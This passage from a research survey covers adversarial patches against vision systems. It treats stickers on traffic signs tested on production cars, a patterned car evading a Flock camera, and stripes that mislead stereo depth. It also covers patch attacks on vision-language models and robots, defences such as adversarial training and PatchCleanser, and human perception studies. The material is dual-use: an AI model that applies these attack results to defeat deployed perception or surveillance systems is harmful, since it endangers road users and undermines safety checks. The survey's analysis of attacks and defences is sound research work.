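The printed toaster sticker lay on a table and fooled a network that the sticker's makers could inspect. On a road, a printed pattern has to work while the camera moves, usually against a commercial product whose internal workings the attacker doesn't know. Some patterns have worked under these conditions. But when Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 28 of the 30 combinations they tested failed.

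### What a printed pattern has to survive

A stop sign that is 210 pixels wide in a photo taken from 5 metres away is only 35 pixels wide from 30 metres, which removes much of the detail in a sticker on it. Viewing the sign from the side squeezes the pattern, motion blurs it, and printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Averaging over simulated views when designing a pattern, as Athalye and colleagues did for their turtle, can help it work despite some of these changes.

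Lighting can affect whether a patch works, and light alone can mislead a model. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Another team made patches that disrupt sign recognition when headlights shine on them at night, but not by day.

A car's camera also records each sign many times. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in just over two seconds, and a camera that records 20 frames a second captures about 45 in that time. A published photograph of a successful attack may show only one of those frames.

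### Detectors and classifiers

Cars and surveillance cameras mostly use detectors, which report every object they find, instead of classifiers, which give the whole picture one label. YOLOv3, a detector used in many of these studies, divides the picture into a grid. For each cell, it predicts several boxes that might contain an object and gives each box a confidence score and category probabilities. It reports the boxes whose confidence is above a threshold.

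An attacker can try to make a detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give an object the wrong category. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) found that with DPatch, an earlier attack on detectors, YOLOv3 often detected the patch itself with high confidence and still found everything else. To hide an object, the attacker has to lower the confidence of every box that would reveal it below the detector's threshold.

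Lee and Kolter computed a patch that did this for objects elsewhere in the scene. It filled roughly 4% to 8% of the picture and appeared at random positions. At YOLOv3's default threshold for live video, the patch reduced the detector's mean average precision from 40.9 to 7.2. DPatch reduced it only to 26.8 when the researchers restricted it to colours that an image file can hold. A random picture reduced it almost as much as DPatch did, so covering objects probably explains some of the drop caused by Lee and Kolter's patch, but less than half.

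The researchers also printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam connected to YOLOv3. The patch suppressed detections of objects it didn't touch, including moving ones. It had a weaker effect on distant objects and failed to suppress detections with high enough confidence. The attack was white-box, and the researchers gave no success rate for the printed version.

### Early tests on signs, roads and lenses

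The best-known physical attack uses stickers on stop signs. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues reported a 63.5% success rate at hiding a sign from the detector they had used to design the stickers, but only 18.9% against another model. Other researchers put a translucent sticker on the camera lens, which altered every picture without changing the scene.

Keen Security Lab later tested a commercial driving system. *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* describes how the lab misled the system's lane recognition with stickers on the road, an error that could steer a car into oncoming traffic. The team had full access to the Autopilot computer, and the software dates from 2018, so the result is weak evidence of what an outsider could do to a current Tesla.

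### Stickers on signs and four production cars

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether sign attacks work on products in general. They chose the three attacks with the best evidence of transfer between research models: Eykholt et al. (2018), Zhao et al. (2019) and Jia et al. (2022). None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang's team recreated the attacks and used two research detectors to compute stickers for stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs.

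The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from major brands, which the researchers agreed not to identify individually. Two recognized stop signs and three recognized speed-limit signs, including one that recognized both. The researchers drove each car towards each sign three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

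| Attack | Transfer between research models, as first reported | Combinations that worked on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

The two successful combinations both targeted the stop-sign recognition of the same car, and they worked on all three runs. That car's stop-sign recognition was more vulnerable than the research models had been, but no attack fooled its speed-limit recognition. Jia and colleagues had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but their attack fooled none of these four cars.

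Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because they counted all of each brand's sales after testing only one of its models. Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out occasional successes in the other 28.

### Why success in most frames may not be enough

One reason for the failures may be that cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed that place. Because such a car stores a sign after a brief detection, an attack that hides a sign must work during the whole approach, while a fake sign has to fool the car only briefly.

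Wang and colleagues divide the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorize a sign. If the attack's success rates in these stretches are f₁ to fₘ, they estimate its overall success as

hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

An attacker who succeeded 50% of the time in each of five stretches would hide a real sign only 3% of the time but make a fake one appear 97% of the time.

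The researchers then measured printed white-box attacks on stop signs at different distances, using research detectors. The last column is their estimate for a car with a memory, averaged over several speeds and memorization times.

| Attack | 25–30 m | 15–20 m | 5–10 m | Average over all distances | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, 2018 | 100% | 65.4% | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
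| Zhao, 2019 | 100% | 99.2% | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia, 2022 | 74.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The formula treats the stretches as independent. If a sticker that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next, which seems plausible, the true rates for hiding a sign would be higher.

Memory can't explain all the failures on the production cars either. The car that didn't remember stop signs still resisted all six attacks on them, while two attacks fooled the car that did remember them. Differences between the cars' recognition models must therefore matter too. The test speed may also have made signs harder to hide than they would be in traffic. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, which gave the cars about 22 seconds to detect a sign while covering 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour, they would have had less than four seconds.

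Fake signs may be a greater danger than hidden ones. Wang and colleagues transferred the attacks by Zhao's team to six other research detectors and estimated a success rate of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear. They didn't test fake signs on the production cars, so the low success rate there applies only to hiding.

### Cars with other sensors

Printed patterns mainly threaten cameras. Gupta and Passerone rate the skill needed to attack a camera as low, since a printed patch may be enough. They rate the skill needed to attack lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as medium. Manufacturers differ in how much they rely on cameras. Tesla's current system has 8 to 11 outside cameras and no lidar, while Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

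Other sensors can help a car notice that its cameras have missed an obstacle, especially if the system makes a separate decision from each sensor's data and compares the results. Gupta and Passerone warn that when a system merges the data earlier, an error from one sensor can spread into the shared representation. Researchers have also built physical objects that mislead cameras and lidar at the same time. Distance measurements are also little help in reading the number on a speed-limit sign.

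### The patterned Toyota and the camouflage shirts

In August 2026, the cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen and the video producer Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference. Flock's cameras read number plates and identify vehicles for police and other customers. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He also said that the project, noRecognition, had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection programs it tried.

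These are the maker's claims. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reported that the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as a car. It cautioned that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) also noted large gaps between the simulations and real-world use.

A fuller account in September was less favourable. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves a picture only when its confidence score is at least 75%. With the pattern on the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and the pattern sometimes seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows.

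The demonstration therefore shows that a heavily altered car can escape detection by one commercial camera at least once. It doesn't show how much the pattern contributed, because covering the windows also removes a normal part of a car's appearance. A car with plain vinyl over its body and windows would have been a useful comparison, but neither Carscoops article mentions one. As with the traffic signs, success against research software was a poor predictor of success against the commercial product.

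There is even less evidence for the patterned shirts of the artist Simon Weckert. Dorn (2026), in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*, reports that Weckert tested them in real settings, but gives no detection rates. The shirts are supposed to attract a detector's attention and lower its confidence that the wearer is a person. Weckert calls the work "an art project – not a security product". Gupta and Passerone describe a similar pattern that fooled infrared pedestrian detectors from a range of angles in physical tests, which shows that the idea can work, but not whether a particular shirt will work on a particular street camera.

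### Stripes that mislead depth estimation

Repeated stripes can make a vehicle misjudge how far away an obstacle is, even if it identifies the obstacle correctly. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes this weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate depth by matching two pictures taken side by side. The stripes can cause errors in that matching.

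A stereo system looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift is called the disparity, and nearer objects have a larger one:

distance = k / disparity

where k depends on the lenses and the space between the cameras. Suppose k is 280 and a car is 7 metres away, so that the correct disparity is 40 pixels. If stripes on the car repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in one picture matches its neighbours in the other about as well as it matches itself. A disparity of 50 pixels then seems as good as 40 and puts the car at 5.6 metres, while a disparity of 30 puts it at 9.3 metres.

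*DepthVanish (2025)* expresses the ambiguity as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the cost of matching point x at disparity d, s is the distance between repetitions, and n is any whole number. The system chooses the disparity with the lowest cost, so several nearly equal costs make its choice unreliable.

The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi, found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

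The university's announcement says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but it gives no success rates. In a test in *DepthVanish*, a small patch with a simple repeated pattern hardly changed the distance estimate, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. The pattern's design evidently matters, as well as its repetition.

Damage to the camera can also disrupt stereo matching. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth (2026)* reports tests on a commercial stereo camera. When both lens covers were clean, its distance estimates were stable and close to the true distance. Contaminating the view of one camera distorted the combined estimate, even though the other camera still had a clear view.

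## Do newer models or purpose-built defences stop patches?

Researchers have tried to stop patches by changing how models are trained and by building defences around the models. These attempts also test explanations of why patches work. If patches work because models rely on texture, training models to rely on shape should make patches less effective. If they work because ImageNet is too narrow a training set, models trained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures should resist them.

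### Training for shape

One way to make networks rely on shape is to imitate how human sight develops. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues began training with blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless pictures, roughly what a newborn sees. They then gradually restored sharpness, contrast and colour, following measurements of human sight from birth to age 25.

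The contrast step mattered most. It splits each picture into coarse and fine patterns and deletes those weaker than a threshold, which falls as the simulated age rises. Alone, it raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 73%, while blurring alone raised it only to 41%. The version of the full method that most favoured shape reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range. Another version reached 70% and raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 63.0% to 65.0%.

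The training also made networks more resistant to tiny changes across whole pictures. Under the strongest attack, a version that balanced shape and accuracy was 39% accurate, compared with 11% for an ordinary network. But this attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. The study's "black-box attacks" were random noise, and none of the attacks it lists is a patch.

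These networks would be worth testing against patches, because they seem to have learned more about arrangement than earlier shape-trained networks did. On pictures with a large shape hidden in a scene, such as a teapot formed by parts of a forest, the most shape-biased version recognized 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylized pictures.

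In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested stylized training directly against patches. They trained versions of the vision transformer DeiT on Stylized-ImageNet, which raised one version's shape bias to 93%. They then attacked several models with patches like the Google one, meant to cause any error on any photograph. Models trained on stylized pictures, both transformers and CNNs, were clearly more vulnerable than models trained on ordinary photographs.

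This result shows that a high shape bias isn't enough to protect a model. It doesn't prove that relying on shape makes patches more effective, because the stylized transformers were also poor classifiers and had trained without the random cropping and recolouring that usually make transformers more robust. The most shape-biased one reached only 52.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

In the same test, ordinary transformers withstood patches better than ResNet-50 did, the opposite of what Gu and colleagues had found. Gu's team fitted each patch exactly to one of the transformer's tiles, which may explain part of the difference. How safe a newer design looks can therefore depend on the attack.

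Stylized training can still help against noise and blur, though apparently not because it makes networks rely more on shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) trained a small ResNet on photographs from 20 ImageNet categories and altered versions of them. They counted how often each network followed shape or texture in 100 cue-conflict images, then measured its accuracy on photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and frost.

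| Pictures added to the training photographs | Followed shape | Followed texture | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylized edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings made the network follow shape more often than training on stylized photographs did, but it didn't help the network recognize damaged images. The most robust network followed shape fairly rarely. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylized photographs help because they add variety to the training data, and that following shape more often is a by-product. They didn't test whether either kind of training helps against patches.

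### Models trained on far more pictures

Vision-language models are trained on much larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, but patches can still change their answers. In November 2026, Ai, Chen and colleagues reported an attack that needs only a model's written answers (*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*). They tested it mainly on four open models (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP) by trying to make them answer "Unknown".

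Most of the researchers' results are similarity scores between the model's answer and the target text, not success rates. The four models scored between 0.37 and 0.52 without patches, and between 0.80 and 0.88 with them. On ImageNet photographs, the scores were 0.81 for Qwen2-VL, 0.80 for InternVL, 0.77 for Claude 3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4V. The researchers counted a targeted attack as successful above 0.8, so the average scores for the two commercial models fell below their threshold. In a separate comparison of attack methods, theirs succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 91% and 93% for two white-box attacks.

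A control experiment suggests that the patterns did more than cover part of the picture. When Ai and colleagues blanked out the same regions instead, the scores of three models stayed between 0.46 and 0.48, versus about 0.85 with the patterns.

These patches could fill up to four of 49 tiles, or about 8% of the picture, but in most experiments they were much fainter than the toaster sticker, changing no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers tested them only on digital files. Several of the target texts, including "Unknown" and "I do not know", are refusals to answer rather than names of wrong objects, although "Bomb" worked about as well. GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would perform.

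Forcing a particular wrong answer can be much harder than causing an error. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) showed this with small changes to whole pictures instead of patches. The researchers attacked only the image encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of each model's weights. Another language model then judged whether the resulting description had lost the original picture's meaning or matched the meaning of a randomly chosen target picture. The table gives success rates for changes of up to 5% of the range from black to white.

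| Model | Description no longer fits the original | Description fits the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Granite-Vision 3.2, 2 billion | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM, 7 billion | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

A good language component evidently can't make up for an encoder that passes on the wrong information. But all four models are small, and the attackers had full access to the encoders.

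Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, used another white-box attack to make vision-language models overlook an object. They changed the picture until the encoder's features for the object had nearly the same averages and spread as those for the background. The models then tended to leave the object out of their descriptions, while still mentioning up to 86% of the other objects. Feature statistics therefore still matter in these models, even though the features carry much more meaning than simple textures do.

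Models that control machines have the same weakness. Some patches are computed to distract robots from their instructions. Zini and colleagues also cite an attack on vision-language models for driving that changed the planned path in 70% of physical trials.

Narrow training data therefore can't be the main reason attacks work. Several of these models have similar image encoders, so their failures aren't fully independent. But Ai and colleagues obtained similar scores for Qwen2-VL and InternVL, whose encoders differ from CLIP's.

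### Adversarial training

A more direct approach is to train on attacks. In adversarial training, the network learns to label adversarial examples correctly, and the program computes new ones as the network changes. The objective is

min_θ E[max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

where f_θ is the network with weights θ, x is a photograph, y is its correct label and L is the usual loss. The inner part searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower this worst-case loss, averaged over the training photographs. To train against patches, the program would replace x + δ with a photograph containing a patch and search over the patch's pixels and positions.

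Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 95% on an ordinary photograph and 0.2% after the worst permitted change, while another gives it 74% and 41%. Ordinary training favours the first network because its loss on the unaltered photograph is 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the second. The second network is better under adversarial training, which minimises the worst-case loss, because that loss is 0.89 instead of 6.2.

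The example also shows why making a network more robust can lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training makes the network ignore non-robust features, so it can't use them to classify ordinary photographs either. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that networks were less sensitive to both shape and texture after such training. Searching for attacks also takes time. Lu and colleagues needed 4.6 times as much computing for adversarial training as for their developmental method.

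Adversarial training often biases a network towards shape, according to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020). Shape bias and robustness could therefore be linked because training for robustness changes both. The same study found that individual units in these networks mostly detected simple features useful for recognising both shape and texture, rather than specialising in shape.

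One test with traffic signs is harder to interpret. *REAP* (2022), a collection of sign photographs for testing patches, includes an experiment with patches that could cover the whole sign. These patches fooled ordinary detectors more than 99% of the time, but an adversarially trained detector still often found the signs. It may have recognized them by their outlines, or the attack may have failed to find the best patch, giving what the researchers call "a false sense of security".

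### Why the attacker must know the defence

A failed attack shows only that one search found no working patch. Suppose a defence blurs every picture before classifying it. A patch that depends on fine detail will fail, and the defence will look effective. But an attacker who knows about the blurring can include it in the search, just as Athalye and colleagues included changes of angle and lighting, and may find a coarser pattern that survives. Researchers call an attack designed around a known defence an adaptive attack.

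An attack can also miss a weakness in the model itself. Some vision transformers looked much more robust under standard patch attacks than when Lovisotto and colleagues directly targeted the models' attention mechanism.

Simple filters do little even against attacks that don't adapt much. When Ai and colleagues tried smoothing, image compression and other changes to the picture, the similarity scores for three models fell from 0.83–0.86 to 0.71–0.79.

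Certified defences avoid this uncertainty because their proofs cover every patch of a given kind, including patches designed by attackers who know everything about the defence.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

PatchGuard, the certified defence that discards the most suspicious region, needs a network with small receptive fields, which greatly lowers its accuracy. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) can protect any image classifier. It masks parts of the picture and compares the classifier's predictions. A mask that hides the whole patch leaves only genuine parts of the scene visible, but nobody knows which mask that is.

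The defence first needs a set of masks such that at least one of them hides any possible patch. If the masks are m pixels wide and each starts s pixels after the last, they cover every patch up to p pixels wide when

m = p + s − 1

Suppose a picture consists of 12 vertical strips and a patch can cover two neighbouring ones. With s = 3, the masks must be four strips wide. Mask A covers strips 1 to 4, B covers 4 to 7, C covers 7 to 10, and D, moved back one strip to fit inside the picture, covers 9 to 12. Any two neighbouring strips lie completely under at least one mask.

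In the first round, the classifier labels the picture once with each mask. If all the labels match, the defence reports that label. If they differ, it takes each minority label in turn, keeps the mask that produced it, and adds each mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time. It accepts a minority label only if the classifier gives that label every time. If no minority label passes, the defence reports the majority label.

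Suppose the picture shows a banana with a patch on strips 5 and 6. Only mask B hides the patch, and the attacker has designed the patch to produce different wrong answers under the other masks.

| First mask | First answer | Answers after adding A, B, C and D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "lemon" | "lemon", "banana", "lemon", "lemon" | rejected |
| B | "banana" | "banana" all four times | accepted |
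| C | "toaster" | not tested, majority answer | |
| D | "toaster" | not tested, majority answer | |

A simple vote would have chosen "toaster". The second round rejects "lemon" because adding mask B hides the patch and changes the answer. It accepts "banana" because the patch is already hidden and another mask doesn't change the answer.

The guarantee holds only if the classifier labels the unpatched photograph correctly under every pair of masks. A wrong answer then can't be unanimous in the first round or pass the second, because in each round at least one mask hides the patch and restores the correct answer. If the correct answer is in the minority after the first round, it passes the second, because once the first mask hides the patch, the classifier gives the correct answer under every second mask. If the correct answer is in the majority, the defence rejects every other answer and reports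 the correct one by default. The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like.

For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, six mask positions in each direction give 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide. Checking every pair takes 666 classifications per picture. Using fewer masks would be faster, but each would have to be larger and would hide more of the object.

In 2021, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9% of unpatched ImageNet photographs and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the picture. Both figures were far higher than PatchGuard's for the same patch size. The certified figure is a minimum, because attacks may also fail on many of the other photographs.

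Newer models may make masking more practical because some still classify images well when regions are missing. When Naseer and colleagues blanked out half the tiles in ImageNet photographs, DeiT-small still classified about 70% correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50.

PatchCleanser works by hiding the patch. This is enough to restore the right answer because a patch usually outweighs the evidence for the object without destroying it. The method does not change the network's preference for texture or shape.

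### Later certified defences

*PatchDEMUX* (May 2025) still described PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for classifiers that give one label per picture, and extended it to classifiers that can give several. To reduce computation, *PatchCURE* (2023) had already adapted double masking to also cover parts of a network's intermediate features. *CertMask* (November 2025) used PatchCleanser as the main baseline for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of ImageNet pictures.

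*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) shows how much the guarantee depends on the classifier. It uses PatchCleanser with classifiers trained to cope with masked pictures. The patches covered 2.4% of the picture.

| | Wide CNN | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, ordinary training | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Certified accuracy, mask-aware training | 53.5% | 60.0% |
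| Accuracy under a computed patch, no defence | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Same patch, PatchCleanser with ordinary training | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Same patch, PatchCleanser with mask-aware training | 80.9% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, PatchCleanser made the results slightly worse because the classifiers often misread masked signs. Mask-aware training fixed most of this and lowered accuracy on unpatched signs by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. But the researchers computed the patch against the undefended classifiers, so a patch designed to defeat PatchCleanser might reduce accuracy further, though not below the certified figures for the tested signs.

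PatchCleanser can only certify a photograph if someone supplies the correct label. Its certified accuracy on a test set therefore estimates how well the defence will work on similar pictures, but a car can't use that figure to check its reading of the sign ahead. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify answers after deployment, for pictures that already contain a patch.

Other defences guarantee only a warning that a picture may contain a patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) covers this kind of guarantee, among others. A warning is useful if a person can check the picture, but Xiang and colleagues point out that in a driverless car, an attacker could cause trouble by making the system warn constantly and never give an answer.

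### Outside the guarantee

A certificate applies only to patches up to the size the defender planned for. If the patch is larger, part of it may stick out from under every mask. Planning for larger patches requires larger masks. With the same number of masks, doubling the patch width from 32 to 64 pixels increases the mask width from 64 to 90 pixels. Two masks could then hide almost a third of the picture, and fewer photographs would pass the test.

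PatchCleanser's basic guarantee similarly fails when an image contains several patches, because one mask may hide one patch and leave another in view. Xiang and colleagues also adapted the defence for two patches. The most direct adaptation treats each pair of masks as a single mask, but the classifier must then recognize the object with up to four masks in place.

The patch's shape seems to matter less. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) tested small networks that an early method had trained against square patches. For lines, diamonds and other shapes with about the same number of pixels, certified accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points on handwritten digits and 6 on CIFAR-10. However, masks can't protect against faint changes to the whole picture, such as those Zini and colleagues used.

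The proof holds whatever the patch contains, so for a certified photograph it also covers a written word that fits within the permitted area. But Goh, Olah and colleagues repeated their words in eight places on each photograph, and a guarantee for one small patch does not cover that.

The proof also assumes that the right answer stays the same when part of the picture disappears. That is reasonable for recognising a banana, but not for reading a speed limit, because covering one digit can make the limit impossible to determine.

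## Do people make the same mistakes?

People respond to some of the patterns that fool networks, though much more weakly. The claim that models group pictures by statistics "instead of meaning" implies that people do something different, and a person would probably not call a banana a toaster because of a sticker on the table. But part of the difference arises because researchers ask people and networks different questions.

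### A glimpse of an altered picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ten CNNs to compute changes to photographs that made the networks choose the wrong label from a pair, such as "dog" for a cat. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the picture much as the human eye does away from the centre of gaze. Pixel values changed by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is visible but generally too little to mislead someone with time to look.

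Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and pressed one of two buttons. As a control, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. The upside-down changes altered the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

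Most people also did worse with the upright changes: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. In that experiment, the upright changes raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points.

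The changes might simply have made the animals harder to see. To test this, Elsayed's team showed people pictures of something else, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and made them choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, people chose the category the picture had been altered towards. But the changes may still have caused some of the errors in the main test by hiding detail. Veerabadran and colleagues found that 50 people classifying altered cats and dogs without a time limit had an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control pictures.

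### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran's team then tried much smaller changes, between 2 and 16 on the same scale, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each person saw two versions of one photograph side by side. In one experiment, with 389 people, the researchers altered the two versions towards different categories. For example, they might alter one version of a photograph of an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

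People's choices matched the networks' 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. They can't have been picking the more distorted version every time, because their choices between the same two pictures depended on the question they were asked. With the smallest change, people chose as the attack intended on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to compute the changes.

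This comparison is unusually fair because the people and the network chose between the same two options. Inattentive participants would move the human figure towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider that a minor factor. They attribute most of the gap to the networks' narrower experience, training for a single task, poor handling of three-dimensional structure and lack of feedback between layers.

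People also chose changes computed on networks with self-attention over changes computed on CNNs 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention changes followed the edges in a picture more closely. This suggests that people and self-attention networks are both sensitive to contours, although edge strength only weakly predicted people's individual choices.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small image changes computed on more robust networks can strongly alter the category that people see, while changes computed on ordinary networks don't. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) makes the informal observation that attacks that fooled a more robust model quite often changed what the researchers themselves saw. The weak effects in the earlier experiments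 therefore don't prove that human vision resists all small changes, because ordinary networks may just be poor at finding the changes that affect people.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a network's mistakes. They began with 48 "fooling images", computer-generated patterns that resemble no particular object but that AlexNet classified as, for example, "bagel" or "pinwheel". Two hundred people saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from its labels for the other patterns. They guessed which was AlexNet's and were right 74% of the time.

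In another version, people answered "What is this?" by choosing from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that 90% of them agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) object to this measure in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* Guessing would produce an average of one match in 48, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one. Someone who guesses has a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so about 45% of people who guessed would count as agreeing with the machine. Participants matched the machine on an average of 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing.

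The choice of wrong options mattered even more. AlexNet classified one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, as "volcano". That is easy to guess if the alternatives are a bagel and a computer keyboard, but Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a glowing orange curve. With four options per pattern, guessing would produce 25% agreement with the model. People agreed with it 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% when the alternatives also shared features with the pattern.

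The researchers chose the similar options by eye to make the test hard. But the network had the same alternatives available and had still given its label a probability of more than 99%. The colours and curves evidently helped people narrow the possibilities, while the network treated them as enough to identify one category in a thousand.

Zhou and Firestone conjectured that if an attack's pattern is visible, robust and able to fool other accurate networks, people will tend to think it looks like the target. Dujmović's team tested patterns that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way. When the answer choices were similar, people agreed with the networks less often than if they had guessed at random. This counts against the conjecture, at least for patterns that fill the whole picture.

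### Patches in front of people

One of Zhou and Firestone's experiments used visible patches. They took 22 photographs in which Karmon and colleagues had placed a small patch in a corner. In one, a network labeled a subway train as a milk can. Participants chose between the network's label and a random one, with example photographs of both. For every picture, participants chose the network's label more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that participants agreed with the network about 73% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

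This is good evidence that people can see some resemblance between a patch and its target, but it isn't evidence that the patch fooled them. The task was to guess a machine's answer, and every participant could have done that while still seeing a subway train with a coloured square in the corner. The wrong labels were also random, which had already made the fooling images look easier to decipher than they were.

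People can notice ordinary patches. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean photographs with patched ones. They picked out the patched picture 94.5% of the time for a standard attack, but only 4.2% of the time for one designed to be inconspicuous. The study did not ask them to name the object beside the patch, which is a different task from noticing the patch.

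### Pictures that only a model recognizes

Adversarial examples look the same to people but different to a model. Researchers can also make metamers, which are pictures that look different to people but the same to a model. The term comes from the study of colour vision, where it refers to two physically different mixtures of light that can look identical.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with a photograph x₀ and a picture x of random noise. They adjusted the pixels of x until

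F(x) ≈ F(x₀)

where F gives the activations in one chosen layer. Every later layer works only from these activations, so the network goes on to give both pictures the same label. For a BagNet, which ignores the order of its squares, a shuffled photograph comes close to being a metamer of the original.

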